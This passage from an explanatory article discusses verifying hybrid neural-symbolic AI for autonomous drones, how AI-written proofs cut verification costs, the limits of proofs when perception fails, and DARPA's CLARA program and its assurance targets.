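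This kind of training makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out, so the drone should still check each plan before following it. It can do so only if the plan is in a form that a model checker can analyse. As *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026) points out, model checking gives strong guarantees for systems with explicit models, which agents based on language models lack. Engineers can get around this by having the language model write a behaviour tree and checking the tree, so that they need no guarantee about the language model itself.

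### Cheaper proofs and unreliable perception

Proofs about software used to take a great deal of work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the CompCert compiler took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof code, and the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. As late as May 2026, Yao wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that the cost of verified code kept most companies from using it in production.

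Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained why AI could change this. A language model's mistakes matter little when it writes proofs, because a small, trusted program checks every step and rejects invalid proofs. The model can try again until one passes. Lean checked the Fermat proof in the same way. According to Anthropic, most of that proof is machine-written. It is about 65 times as long as the seL4 proof, although it concerns mathematics rather than software.

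If AI also reduces the work needed to prove properties of software, the symbolic half of a hybrid will benefit. A drone's route planner, its rule checker and the software that switches to a fallback are ordinary programs, so a small team could then prove properties of them. The team could also redo the proofs whenever the specification changes between missions, as DARPA wanted.

Each proof covers only what its specification covers. If an engineer defines "two metres away" as horizontal distance only, a correct proof still allows the drone to descend onto a roof.

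Making proofs easier to write also doesn't particularly favour deep integration. A safety filter around an end-to-end network is a program too, so a language model could write proofs about it just as easily. The filter may even be easier to prove things about, because it doesn't contain a network.

The neural half of the hybrid remains in doubt, because making proofs easier to produce doesn't make a vision network more reliable. If the network misreads a picture, more computation on the same picture may not help, and neither may a better planner that relies on the network's output. A hybrid that brings in new information, such as a second view of the van or a map of the walls, might correct errors that more computation can't.

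Suppose the drone fails in 3% of missions, 1% because of faults in its planner and rules and 2% because it misperceives something. If proofs eliminated every fault in the planner and rules, the drone would still fail in 2% of missions, and only better perception could reduce that further. Better foundation models could improve perception in both hybrids and end-to-end networks.

### DARPA's newer program, CLARA

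DARPA's response to foundation models can be seen in CLARA, a separate basic research program that it opened in February 2026. CLARA aims to combine many learning and reasoning components into one system with high assurance. Possible applications include autonomous systems, supply chains, medicine, wargaming and the "kill web", the network of sensors, decision tools and weapons that the military uses to attack targets.

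DARPA writes on its program page, *CLARA* (2026), that industry now mostly tacks reasoning components onto a language model or a similar system, and that this usually gives weak assurance. The agency wants reasoning inside the learning instead. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it explains that both the training and the later use of the model should be based on automated reasoning. When reasoning is tacked on, a learned model often sends requests to an external reasoning system.

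By that standard, much of what ANSR's teams built is closer to the approach DARPA now criticises. A language model that writes a program and sends it to an interpreter uses an external system. Grosof, who manages CLARA, gives DeepProbLog as an example of tighter integration, because its neural network learns through the rules.

CLARA accepts language models as a type of neural network. DARPA will not supply them or pay separately for the computing, and each award is limited to $2 million across both phases. That is about 1% of the estimated cost of training Gemini Ultra, so teams will have to adapt existing models or work with small ones. The limit works out to $1 million a year, compared with $1.6 million a year for the ANSR award for TrinityNS, which West Point reports was $6.4 million over four years.

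Grosof's targets for the teams that develop the methods are stricter in some ways than ANSR's:

| Measure | Phase 1 (15 months) | Phase 2 (9 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Full, with no more errors than the best existing system | The same |
| Components combined | At least one kind of learning and one of reasoning | At least two kinds of learning and one of reasoning |
| Computing time | Polynomial when answering | Polynomial when answering and training |
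| Reliability on the combined task | Better than the best existing system | The same |
| Training data | No target | Less than the best existing system |

Polynomial time means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the amount of knowledge. The exact methods in many current hybrids miss this target because the number of cases can double with every added symbol. Six hundred yes-or-no statements have 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, more than 10¹⁸⁰. Grosof proposes exploiting structure to avoid this growth. For example, if the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the system needs only 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 probabilities.

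The saving is safe only if the groups are independent. Wrongly assuming independence can make a network too confident in one symbol, as with the car that had to stop for either a red light or a pedestrian. One prospective bidder asked what happens when nobody knows the structure in advance. DARPA answered that learning the structure is one of the program's challenges, and did not accept that this would make the computation intractable again.

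The programs also test their systems differently. ANSR gave every team the same reconnaissance mission and hired a red team to attack the results. In CLARA, each team proposes its own problem, data and benchmark. Independent evaluators check the results and set shared problems at two hackathons, but the published targets, unlike ANSR's, don't limit how much performance a system may lose under adversarial changes. A team could therefore meet most of the targets on a problem that suits its method.

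DARPA does not call CLARA a successor to ANSR, and neither Grosof's presentation nor the agency's answers to bidders mention ANSR. In an amendment, DARPA (2026) set 16 June 2026 as the target date for awards and 22 June as the expected start, so the first phase would last until September 2027. No team appears to have announced an award, and DARPA's CLARA page names no teams.

CLARA's idea of assurance is also narrower than ANSR's. Grosof defines assurance as verifiability with strong explainability, meaning the system can prove its conclusions in steps a person can follow. His example of a built-in safeguard is a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. Under that rule, the system could prove that an attack is permitted because no school bus is nearby, and the proof would be logically valid even if the vision network had missed the bus. When a bidder asked who was responsible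 for linking the networks' outputs to the right symbols, DARPA replied that the teams developing the methods "could" address it.
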